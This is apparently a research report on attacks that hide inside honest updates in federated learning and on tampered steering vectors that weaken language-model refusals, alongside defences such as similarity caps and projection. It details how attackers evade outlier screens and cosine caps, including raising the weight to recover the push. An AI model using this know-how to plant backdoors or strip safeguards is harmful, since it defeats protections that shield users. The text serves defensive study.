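Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the trade-off between backdoor accuracy and cosine similarity for the sentence about pasta. Constrain-and-scale achieved higher backdoor accuracy than training without the penalty and scaling the update up by less, while keeping a high cosine similarity to the previous model. The comparison covers a single sentence, so it shows that including the penalty can help but not how much backdoor accuracy attackers generally lose by being stealthy.

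Their test of a screen that groups updates and discards outliers better shows how much accuracy an attacker loses by evading detection. With 5 malicious participants out of 100, the attacker's updates looked normal and the backdoor accuracy was 50 percent, compared with almost 100 percent for an unrestricted attack. The loss varied between sentences. For some, the backdoored model was almost identical to the shared model, so evading the screen reduced accuracy very little. Others couldn't reach full accuracy while the model stayed close to the shared one, because averaging with honest updates destroyed the backdoor. The loss was much greater for the steering vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested under a similarity cap.

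### Attacks inside the honest spread

Some servers replace the average with a calculation that depends less on extreme values. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. Krum uses only one update per round, the one closest to its nearest neighbours. The designers of such rules expected harmful updates to be far from honest ones.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many weights can be enough. Their attacker estimates the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight, and every malicious participant submits

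$$v_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j.$$

The attacker chooses $z$ low enough that a few honest participants should have values above the malicious value $v_j$. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, $v_j$ becomes the median when two honest participants exceed it. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can be 1.75, because 4 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, and 4 percent of 50 is two. But only 26 participants are honest, and 4 percent of 26 is about one, so this limit is slightly too high. At a $z$ of around 1.4, two honest participants would exceed $v_j$ on average.

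These small shifts do damage because they all point the same way. Suppose 40 honest updates each lie at distance 1 from their common average, in unrelated directions, and 10 identical malicious updates also lie at distance 1 from it. The honest deviations mostly cancel and move the overall average by only about 0.13. The malicious ones move it by 0.2, and the attacker can repeat this in every round.

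Krum can even be more likely to select a malicious update than any honest one. Two of these honest updates are about 1.41 apart, while a malicious update at a distance of 0.5 from the average is only about 1.12 from each honest one.

In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who controlled 20 percent of the participants could reduce an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent. The attacker could also insert backdoors without reducing accuracy. The attacker used the controlled participants' data to estimate the spread of honest updates, which works if all participants' data come from the same distribution.

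Shejwalkar and Houmansadr looked for the most damaging update that still fits in with the honest ones. Their attacker starts from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$, chooses a harmful direction $p$, and goes as far as possible:

$$\max \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i \lVert \bar\Delta + \gamma p - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert.$$

The malicious update can't be farther from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. A stricter version limits the sum of its squared distances from the honest updates instead. Neither version requires the attacker to know which rule the server uses.

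In one comparison on images, 20 percent of participants were malicious and could not see the others' updates. Baruch and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 30.0 percentage points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack reduced it by 44.5 points when the attackers did not know the server's rule and by 45.6 points when they did, so hiding the rule reduced the loss of accuracy by only about one point.

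They also proposed a defence that removes outlying updates, much as the spectral signatures method removes poisoned training examples. With another network trained on the same images, this defence reduced the largest loss of accuracy from 32.5 to 6.3 points, even with an attack designed against it. Its theoretical guarantee applies only if all the honest participants have similar data. On handwriting, where participants' data did differ, they report a substantial advantage over earlier rules only against attackers who couldn't see honest updates.

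### A 2025 test with one attacker

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these rules against an attacker who controls one of 100 participants and doesn't know which rule the server uses. The server selects 10 participants per round, so the attacker takes part in about 5 of the attack's 50 rounds. The attacker simulates several different participants and looks for a trigger that works on all of them.

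The table shows attack success rates in percent. The first three columns are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with two types of network (ResNet18 and VGG16). The last column is for TinyImageNet, a harder collection.

| Server's rule | ResNet18, mild differences in data | ResNet18, extreme differences | VGG16, mild differences | TinyImageNet, mild differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
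| Plain averaging | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Norm clipping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| FoolsGold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| FLTrust | 46 | 38 | 100 | 99 |
| Krum | 43 | 47 | 99 | 1 |
| Median | 100 | 76 | 100 | 20 |

FoolsGold's failure is unsurprising because it had no second malicious update to compare. FLTrust and Krum did better with ResNet18 than the table suggests. The trigger fooled a clean ResNet18 model 50 percent of the time, so success rates of 38 to 47 percent are not evidence of a backdoor. But FLTrust failed on TinyImageNet and both rules failed with VGG16, so no rule in the table worked in all four settings.

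The clipping results for ResNet18 in the table use a cap of 1.0. Lowering the cap to 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate only from 100 to 91 percent. At that cap, an attacker selected five times can contribute a total of about 0.05, assuming equal weights. The lower cap worked much better against A3FL, an older attack, whose success rate fell from 99 to 24 percent with one attacker. With five attackers, A3FL still succeeded 79 percent of the time.

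Qin and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed. On TinyImageNet, the attack did better against clipping than against plain averaging, which has no defence, so differences of about ten points may well be due to chance.

### How differences among honest participants loosen the limits

Participants usually hold only data that they generated themselves. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues note in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) that the data are therefore likely to differ between participants, and that nobody could verify that they were alike without looking at private data. The server has to allow for updates that are unusual but honest.

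The attacker has more room when honest updates differ more from one another. If all honest updates are at a distance of 1 from the average in unrelated directions, the attacker can also go to about 1 under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's condition. If just two of the honest updates are at a distance of 3, they are 4.24 apart, and the attacker can also go to 3. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences among participants as a proxy for what an attacker can do.

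Qin and colleagues found that A3FL's success rate against Krum rose from 11 to 71 percent when the differences between participants' data became extreme. They attribute this to honest updates being so scattered that the malicious one no longer stood out. Such differences can also hinder an attacker. With plain averaging, A3FL's success rate fell from 99 to 17 percent, possibly because a trigger developed on one participant's data worked less well when the others trained on very different data.

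Checking the accuracy of each submitted model has the same problem, because honest participants can also submit inaccurate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of honest training on an image classifier that was already 91 percent accurate. In those rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model that was only 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing. The participants' data covered the types of image very unevenly, but the average of all the models was still good. Rejecting every inaccurate model would have made the shared model worse.

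Clipping is gentler than rejection because it shortens an unusual participant's update without changing its direction. But the server still has to choose a cap. Suppose most users of a keyboard write in English and their updates have lengths of up to 2, while a few write in Welsh and their updates have a length of 6. A cap of 2 shrinks the Welsh updates to a third of their length, so the keyboard learns Welsh more slowly. Raising the cap to 6 would leave them intact but let every attacker push the model three times as far.

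## Rejecting steering vectors that resemble a known harmful direction

A hub that hosts steering vectors can reject those that resemble a known harmful direction. The best-studied direction of this kind affects whether a model refuses a request, and anyone with the model's weights can estimate it.

### Two differences between averages

To make a steering vector for bold text, someone collects pairs of requests that are identical except that one of each pair also asks for bold text. They run the model on all of them and record the activation $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token. With $N$ pairs, where $x_i^+$ asks for bold text and $x_i^-$ doesn't, the steering vector is

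$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^-).$$

A user then chooses a weight $\alpha$ and adds $\alpha v$ to the activations in the same layer.

The anti-refusal direction $r$ comes from the same calculation with different texts. It is the average activation for $M$ harmless requests minus the average for $M$ harmful ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_\ell(p_j^{\text{safe}}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_\ell(p_j^{\text{harm}}).$$

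Adding $r$ moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless requests, which makes the model less likely to refuse. Many papers instead use $-r$, which they call the refusal direction, so every cosine has the opposite sign.

Suppose a model had only two activations, one that reflects formatting and one that is higher for harmless requests. If texts that ask for bold average (5, 3.2) and the same texts without that instruction average (1, 3.0), then $v = (4, 0.2)$. If harmless requests average (2, 6) and harmful ones (2, 1), then $r = (0, 5)$. The cosine between $v$ and $r$ is 0.05 rather than zero because the instruction to use bold also happened to raise the second activation slightly, and the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones.

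Adding $\alpha v$ moves the activations along $r$ by

$$\alpha\,\lVert v \rVert \cos(v, r).$$

Suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is below 3, and that number is 1 for a harmful request. With a weight of 3 and a vector of length 4, a cosine of 0.05 raises the number to 1.6, so the model still refuses. A cosine of 0.4 raises it to 5.8, so the model answers.

Steering vectors made for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a vector that gets models to answer in JSON. On 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak, it raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0 to 11.5 percent. A vector for general compliance, built entirely from harmless instructions, raised Llama-3-8B's from 2 to 38.5 percent.

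Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' word choices most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to answer. A model that opens its reply with a curly bracket instead of the usual apology tends to continue without refusing. So a formatting instruction unrelated to safety can still affect refusals.

### Altered vectors that pass an ordinary inspection

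An attacker can deliberately make this overlap much larger. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that small changes to the texts behind a steering vector can turn the vector towards $r$. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four attributes: answers in Spanish, answers in French, lower-case text and bold text. For each of the eight combinations, they compared the altered vectors with a clean one at the same weight.

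| | Clean vectors | Altered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with $r$ | Within 0.10 of zero | 0.22 to 0.59 |
| Attack success rate | Below 11% for seven combinations, 25% for the other | 20% to 55% |

The success rates come from 100 harmful requests per test, with three language models voting on whether each answer was harmful. The altered vectors raised the rate by 19 to 51 percentage points.

Recomputing the vector from its published texts doesn't reveal the tampering, because the altered texts produce the same vector each time. A cryptographic certificate doesn't reveal it either, since it proves only that the maker did the calculation correctly. Reading the texts doesn't help much. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 960 altered texts for harmful content or signs of tampering, it flagged 17, and 11 of those were versions of a single sentence about refrigerators.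 It flagged none of the 320 clean texts.

Testing the vector on harmless requests is no better as a screen. The altered vectors produced the advertised style about as often as the clean ones, and the two largest changes were improvements, of 8 and 11 points. The one exception was lower-case text on Gemma, but even the clean vector worked only 14 percent of the time there, so a user would probably have discarded it. The altered vectors weren't unusually long either. For seven of the eight combinations, the altered vector was 0.96 to 1.20 times as long as the clean one.

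What does give these vectors away is how they respond to harmful requests, or their angle to $r$.

### Rejecting a vector or repairing it

The similarity cap accepts a vector only if

$$\cos(v, r) \le \tau.$$

Projection accepts every vector but first removes its component along $r$. If $\hat r = r/\lVert r \rVert$ is the anti-refusal direction scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

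With $r = (1, 0)$, for example, projecting out $r$ turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). A vector whose cosine with $r$ is $c$ keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. That is 99.5 percent at a cosine of 0.10, and still 81 percent at 0.59, the highest average in the experiment. Projection therefore leaves most of an altered vector intact, including the part that produces Spanish or bold text.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the altered and clean vectors projection closes:

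$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{altered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{projected}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{altered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Over the eight combinations, projection removed an average of 82 percent of the increase in attack success rate that came from altering the vector. For example, if the clean vector had a success rate of 5 percent and the altered one 50 percent, removing 82 percent of the difference would lower the rate to about 13 percent. In three combinations, the projected vector was no more harmful than the clean one. Projection changed how often the advertised style appeared by at most 9 points. In the seven combinations that worked properly, projecting the clean vector changed the attack success rate by at most 5 points and the frequency of the advertised style by at most 2.

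| | Similarity cap | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | $r$ for the same model and layer, and a limit $\tau$ | $r$ for the same model and layer |
| Honest vector with a cosine below $\tau$ | Unchanged | Loses a small component |
| Honest vector with a cosine above $\tau$ | Rejected | Usable, but loses a larger component |
| What gets through | Any push along $r$ within the limit, and harm in other directions | Harm in other directions |

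Estimating $r$ takes little compute. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the defender runs the model only once on each. But a direction computed for one model does not apply to another, whose activations may not have the same number of dimensions, so a hub needs a separate $r$ for every model and every layer that people steer.

A hub and a user may prefer different defences. If a hub projects the vectors it distributes, they no longer match the ones that users compute from the published texts, which defeats the purpose of publishing the texts. A user can avoid this by recomputing the vector before projecting it. Rejecting an upload also gives the hub a reason to inspect the uploader's other vectors, whereas someone who only projects a vector may never learn that it was malicious.

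Neither defence targets harm that leaves refusals intact. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious plug-in can promote brands while the model keeps refusing harmful requests. The paper also reports that none of eight steering libraries had signatures or hash checks. Directions with no obvious link to refusal can also break a model's safeguards. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even random directions did.

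### How well the cosine predicts harm

A cap on the cosine makes sense only if vectors with a higher cosine do more harm. In the experiment with altered vectors, the two were only loosely related. Two combinations whose cosine rose by 0.35 and 0.37 gained 19 and 25 points of attack success, while two whose cosine rose by 0.47 and 0.49 gained 51 and 44.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using nine vectors that nobody had tampered with. The vectors were for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and the models were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They added each vector with weights between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, presented both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. The attack success rate rose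 by up to 57 percentage points and fell by up to 50.

For each vector, they calculated how fast the success rate rises with the weight:

$$\text{slope}(v) = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}.$$

Then they fitted a straight line, separately for each model, that predicts this slope from the vector's cosine. Li and colleagues used the refusal direction, so in terms of $r$ the line is

$$\text{slope}(v) \approx \gamma_0 + \gamma\,\cos(v, r),$$

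with the sign of their coefficient reversed. For the five models with more than 3 billion parameters, the cosine explained between 61 and 98 percent of the variation in slope, depending on the model and the type of request. For the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained 66 and 88 percent in two of the three settings but only 2 percent in the other.

This is strong evidence that the cosine is a useful warning sign, though each line is based on only nine vectors, and all six models date from 2023 or 2024.

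But the component along $r$ caused only a small part of the effect. When Li and colleagues projected it out, the average change in attack success rate shrank by 15 to 25 percent on the five larger models and by 11 percent on Qwen 3B. With one jailbreak template on Qwen 14B, for instance, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

That figure is far from 82 percent. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Li and colleagues averaged over all changes, including those that made models safer, but most of the difference more likely comes from how the vectors were made. An attacker who deliberately turns a vector towards $r$ puts the additional harm along $r$, where projection can remove it. When an honest vector weakens refusals, the effect comes from whatever happened to be in the texts used to make it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one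 direction, and that later layers may also rebuild the component that projection removed.

When a vector was not designed to evade the screen, its cosine with the known harmful direction can indicate that it is risky, even if most of the risk comes from other parts of the vector. This favours capping the cosine over projecting out the harmful direction, because rejecting a vector also removes the harmful parts that projection would leave in place. The advantage may not hold against an attacker who designs the vector to stay under the cap.

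### Choosing the limit

One way to choose $\tau$ is to set it well above the cosines that would arise by chance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and $r$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Llama-3.1-8B, where $d = 4{,}096$, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A limit of 0.10 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and roughly one random vector in ten billion would exceed it.

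Unlike random vectors, honest vectors come from the same model's activations as $r$, and both reflect features of language that the model uses for many purposes. If honest vectors' cosines with $r$ had a standard deviation of 0.05, a limit of 0.10 would reject about 23 in every 1,000 of them. A defender should therefore measure the spread of these cosines for each model. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which compares vectors for text with vectors for images, similarly divides each cosine by the standard deviation of a baseline.

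The eight clean vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues all had cosines within 0.10 of zero, and the altered ones averaged at least 0.22. Any limit between these values would separate the averages. But eight clean vectors are so few that, even if they were independent, accepting all of them would be compatible with wrongly rejecting 31 percent of clean vectors in the long run. The clean vectors also cover only languages and simple formatting, and the attacker wasn't trying to stay under a limit.

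A defender can also start from the amount of harm that is tolerable. If a vector's weight is $\alpha$ and the defender will accept a predicted rise of $D$ points in attack success rate, compared with a vector at a cosine of zero, the fitted lines imply

$$\tau = \frac{D}{\gamma\,\alpha}.$$

The next table applies this to the results of Li and colleagues, with a tolerance of 5 points and a weight of 1. It uses the template for which they reported the clearest effect.

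| Model | $\gamma$, harmful requests alone | Limit $\tau$ | $\gamma$, with a jailbreak template | Limit $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 22 | 0.22 | −1 | None |
| Llama 7B | 18 | 0.28 | 37 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B | 52 | 0.10 | 82 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 7B | 27 | 0.19 | 125 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 14B | 20 | 0.25 | 181 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 32B | 29 | 0.17 | 193 | 0.03 |

A limit of 0.10 would be strict enough for every model if people sent only plain harmful requests. With the jailbreak template, it would allow a predicted rise of 19 points on Qwen 32B. A limit of 0.03 would prevent that rise, but it is only about twice the standard deviation for random vectors in a model of that size, so it would probably reject a large share of benign vectors.

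These limits are rough. The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the weight, and a vector used at a weight of 3 would need a limit three times as strict. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used weights of 2 to 4, although weights aren't directly comparable between studies because the vectors have different lengths. Li and colleagues conclude from the increase in $\gamma$ with model size that larger models are more sensitive to the angle, but longer vectors, relative to the model's usual activations, may explain part of the increase. A defender could avoid this problem by limiting the push along $r$, $\alpha\,v \cdot \hat r$, as well as the cosine.

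The direction $r$ is only an estimate, which limits how precise $\tau$ can be. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), directions from small random samples of the same data had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction, but a direction from different data had a cosine of only about 0.70. If the estimate has a cosine of $\rho$ with the direction that the defender really wants to block, a vector that just passes the cap can have a cosine with that direction of up to

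$$\tau\rho + \sqrt{(1-\tau^2)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

For $\tau = 0.10$, this is 0.37 if $\rho$ is 0.96, and 0.78 if $\rho$ is 0.70. These are worst cases, in which the vector leans exactly in the direction of the estimate's error, and most benign vectors will be far from them. Still, two hubs with different sets of harmful requests could easily disagree about whether to reject a vector with a cosine of 0.09.

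The reliability of the estimated direction also depends on the layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that repeated estimates of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of further-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. Before relying on $r$, a defender can estimate it several times from different samples and check that the estimates agree.

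### Legitimate vectors that a cap would reject

A vector's purpose is a poor guide to whether it will pass a cap on its cosine with $r$. In the study by Li and colleagues, vectors for sycophancy and for self-awareness consistently had positive cosines with $r$ and increased the attack success rate. A strict enough cap would reject them. Vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems made the models refuse more and had negative cosines, so a cap would accept them.

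People often subtract a vector instead of adding it, which flips the sign of its cosine with $r$. Someone who wants a less sycophantic model subtracts the sycophancy vector, and the result passes the cap. Someone who wants a model that is less hostile to LGBTQ rights might subtract the vector for opposing them. The result has a positive cosine with $r$, so a cap could reject it despite its good purpose. Li and colleagues found that negative weights roughly reversed the effects on safety, so subtracting this vector would probably weaken refusals.

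A cap therefore has to test the vector with the sign that people will actually use. If a hub publishes a vector without a fixed weight, it can require

$$|\cos(v, r)| \le \tau,$$

which covers both signs but also rejects vectors that people would only use to make a model more cautious.

Some ordinary directions are close to the limit of 0.10. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives measurements for a Llama and a Qwen model, which in terms of $r$ are as follows:

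| Direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A persona vector, which changes the character the model adopts | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The model's general identity as an assistant | 0.12 | 0.06 |

All the cosines with random directions were within 0.05 of zero. A limit of 0.10 would reject the persona vector on both models and the assistant direction on Llama. A limit of 0.30 would accept everything in the table, but it would also have accepted some of the altered vectors from Aidakhmetov and colleagues.

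The hardest cases are vectors made to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals as its weight increased. The compliance vector of Xiong and colleagues reduced Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent. Such vectors are useful because they discourage refusal, which is what a cap on similarity to $r$ is supposed to detect. Rejecting them is partly justified, because they make the model easier to misuse, whatever their makers intended.

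An honest maker may be able to build a safer compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues made a second one from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama-3-8B without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 5 percent with the new vector, 36 percent with the original and 4 percent without steering. With a strong jailbreak, the rates were 76, 93 and 73 percent. The model refused 1 percent of harmless requests with the new vector and 2 percent without steering. Xiong and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it covers only one model, which rarely refused harmless requests even without steering.

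## How much attack strength survives under a similarity cap

An attacker who knows about a similarity cap can design a vector to stay under it. For the anti-refusal direction $r$ and a limit $\tau$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_v \; H(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(v, r) \le \tau, \quad B(v) \ge B_{\min}.$$

Here $H$ is the attack success rate, $B$ is how often the advertised style appears, and $B_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable rate. The highest possible $H$ at each $\tau$ forms a frontier between strength and stealth. This maximum can't fall as $\tau$ rises, because a looser cap allows every vector that a stricter one allows. Finding the whole frontier would require testing the model's response to every permitted vector, which isn't feasible. But geometry gives an exact limit on one part of the attack, the push along $r$.

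### The largest push that a cap allows

Split $v$ into a component of length $a$ along $r$ and a perpendicular component of length $b$, which produces the advertised style. The cosine of $v$ with $r$ is then $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. If this can't exceed $\tau$, squaring both sides gives $a^2(1-\tau^2) \le \tau^2 b^2$, so

$$a \le \frac{b\,\tau}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}}.$$

With $b = 1$, a cap of 0.10 allows a push of 0.10, and a cap of 0.30 allows 0.31. Aidakhmetov and colleagues made an altered vector for lower-case text in Llama-3.1-8B that had a cosine of 0.48 without a cap, which corresponds to a push of 0.55. If the benign component stays the same length, a cap of 0.10 therefore leaves the attacker with about 18 percent of the original push, and a cap of 0.30 leaves 57 percent.

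### The five caps tested in June 2026

Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose this vector to test a cap because it had the highest attack success rate of their eight combinations of model and attribute. They then repeated their search for altered texts with caps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, running it three times for each cap and rejecting every candidate whose cosine was above the cap. They tested each resulting vector on 100 harmful requests at a weight of 2.

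| Vector | Cosine with $r$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 4.3% |
| Altered, cap of 0.10 | At most 0.10 | 5.7% |
| Altered, cap of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3% |
| Altered, no cap | 0.48 | 55% |

The capped vectors still made the model answer in lower case, as advertised. With a cap of 0.10, it did so in 87 percent of its answers to harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for the clean vector and 91 percent for the uncapped one.

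The bypass fraction measures how much of the uncapped attack's extra harm survives:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{ASR}_\tau - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{uncapped}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

At a cap of 0.10, the surviving share of attack strength is (5.7 − 4.3)/(55 − 4.3), or 3 percent. At 0.30 it is 8 percent, and it is no higher than 9 percent at any of the five caps.

These fractions depend on very few harmful answers, since the rates of 4.3, 5.7 and 8.3 percent correspond to 13, 17 and 25 answers out of 300. The difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance, so the attack had no detectable effect at a cap of 0.10, but a true bypass fraction of up to about 10 percent would also fit the data. The uncapped success rate varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points, but this barely affects the bypass fraction. Using 42 or 68 percent instead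 of 55 would change the fraction at a cap of 0.10 from 3 percent to 4 or 2 percent.

### Why a fifth of the push did so little harm

If 18 percent of the push produced 18 percent of the extra harm, the attack success rate at a cap of 0.10 would be about 14 percent, or 41 harmful answers out of 300 instead of 17. The model seems to respond very little to a small push along $r$.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of the concept that a steering vector promotes follows an S-shaped curve as the vector's weight increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The paper's tests on real models mostly showed the same shape, but the twelve concepts tested, which included joy, lying and medicine, did not include refusal.

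A simple S-curve through the clean and uncapped results is

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = -3.10 + 3.30\,\frac{a}{0.55}.$$

The next table compares its predictions with those of a straight line, assuming the attacker reaches the cap exactly and keeps the same weight and benign component.

| Cap | Share of the uncapped push | ASR on a straight line | ASR on the S-curve | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
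| 0.05 | 9% | 9% | 6% | At most 9% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 14% | 8% | 5.7% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 18% | 10% | At most 9% |
| 0.20 | 37% | 23% | 13% | At most 9% |
| 0.30 | 57% | 33% | 23% | 8.3% |

The S-curve is a rough guess, since many other curves pass through the same two points. At a cap of 0.10 it predicts 23 harmful answers out of 300, which is compatible with the 17 the researchers counted, but at 0.30 it predicts almost three times the measured rate.

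Li and colleagues found a relationship closer to a straight line. With one jailbreak template, a vector's cosine with $r$ explained at least 85 percent of the variation in its effect for five of their six models. This doesn't contradict the S-curve, because a short stretch of an S-curve is also nearly straight. They also applied each vector at several weights, but the line uses only each vector's average slope between the lowest and highest weights, so it can't show the shape of a single vector's response. Most of the effect remained after they removed the component along $r$, so the line doesn't show how a model responds to that component alone.

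If the response is S-shaped, the protection from a cap depends on how close the model already is to answering. On the curve above, the push allowed at 0.10 raises the attack success rate from 4 to 8 percent. If a jailbreak prompt had already raised the rate to 30 percent, the same push would raise it to 44 percent. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Steering usually changed success rates by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but some vectors often added more than 30 points when combined with a simple jailbreak template. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the capped vectors only on plain harmful requests, so their results don't show how well the cap works against steering combined with a jailbreak.

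Attack strength can also level off at high weights. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a refusal-suppressing vector directly to Gemma-2-2B. At weights of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the model gave harmful answers to 5, 11, 11 and 9 of 22 requests. The small drop at the end could be chance, but doubling the weight from 1.0 to 2.0 clearly didn't help much. An attacker who starts at a weight of 2.0 on that model could lose half the push and, as far as these numbers show, none of the attack's strength. The bypass fraction would then be far above 50 percent, so the 3 percent on Llama is not a general rule for how cosine relates to harm.

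### The search stopped before it reached the cap

Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that the cosine threshold is a "tight bottleneck" on the attack. That may well be true at a threshold of 0.10, but the experiment can't show it at 0.30. There, the search stopped at an average cosine of 0.21, using only about two thirds of the push the threshold allowed, so something other than the threshold must have stopped it.

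Better vectors were available. The uncapped search started from the same texts and reached a cosine of 0.48. Across the eight combinations, such a search edited about 120 tokens per run on average, so the typical edit raised the cosine by around 0.004. The uncapped search must therefore have passed close to 0.30 with texts that obeyed the same editing rules, and the capped search should have been able to get there as well.

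One possible cause is that the two searches accepted changes by different rules. The uncapped search accepted a change if it raised the cosine. The capped search apparently required an improvement in a combined score,

$$\text{score} = \cos(v, r) - 0.2 \times \text{loss},$$

where the loss is higher when the altered text reads less naturally. Under this rule, the search rejects a change that raises the cosine by 0.004 if it also raises the loss by more than 0.02. A small loss of naturalness could therefore block an otherwise useful change, even when the vector is far below the cap. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the cap, the researchers could have run the new search without a cap. If it had also stopped at 0.21, the cap of 0.30 would have had nothing to do with the low success rate.

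Both searches also maximised the cosine instead of harm. This is a convenient shortcut without a cap, because a larger cosine usually means a more harmful vector. Once a vector reaches the cap, the cosine can't guide the search any further, and two vectors with the same cosine can differ greatly in the harm they do. For example, in the main results of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the altered vector with the lowest average cosine of the eight, about 0.22, came from another combination and raised the attack success rate by at least 19 points. In the capped experiment, a cosine of 0.21 raised it by only 4 points.

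The weight probably explains part of the difference. The seven other combinations used weights of 3 or 4, while the capped experiment kept the weight of 2 that the researchers had selected for the uncapped vector. They assume that the attacker recommends a weight along with the vector and picks the one that does the most harm without making the vector look suspicious, so an attacker with a capped vector would choose the weight again.

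The attacker also had to work through the source texts, changing at most five tokens in each and using only similar words. Aidakhmetov and colleagues prove that, if small changes to the input can't cause sudden jumps in the activations, these edits can't move the vector by more than

$$\lVert v_{\text{altered}} - v_{\text{clean}} \rVert \le 2 L n \delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of edits per text, $\delta$ is the farthest that one replacement can move the model's input, and $L$ measures how strongly the activations respond. Halving the number of edits halves this limit on the total change, which includes the push along $r$. They don't estimate $L$, so the formula doesn't give an actual number. A hub that accepts vectors without their source texts loses this protection altogether. Its uploaders can submit any vector they like, including one exactly at the cap.

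The measured success rates are therefore lower bounds on the frontier. They come from one search, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues don't claim that their method finds the best possible attack. These rates can show that an attack works, but a low rate doesn't prove that a defence is effective, because a better search might find a more harmful attack. The result at 0.10 deserves more confidence than the one at 0.30 because the geometry supports it. Even an attacker who reached the 0.10 cap exactly would have less than a fifth of the original push at the same weight.

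No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment as of early October 2026. Yan and colleagues cite the original paper, but their malicious plug-in promotes brands, and they didn't test a similarity cap. A stronger test would maximise the attack success rate directly, choose a new weight for each cap, and include jailbreak prompts.

It would also have to cover more models. Llama-3.1-8B answers immediately, whereas many newer models first write out a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a chain of thought makes refusal steering less effective if it stays fixed while researchers change the activations, but less so if the model can write a new one under steering. A small push could affect such a model much more or much less than it affects Llama.

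### What happens when the attacker turns up the weight

A cap on cosine similarity limits only how large the push along $r$ is relative to the rest of the vector $v$, because the cosine ignores length. The push that reaches the model is $p = \alpha\,\lVert v \rVert \cos(v, r)$, so an attacker can make up for a smaller cosine with a longer vector or a higher weight $\alpha$.

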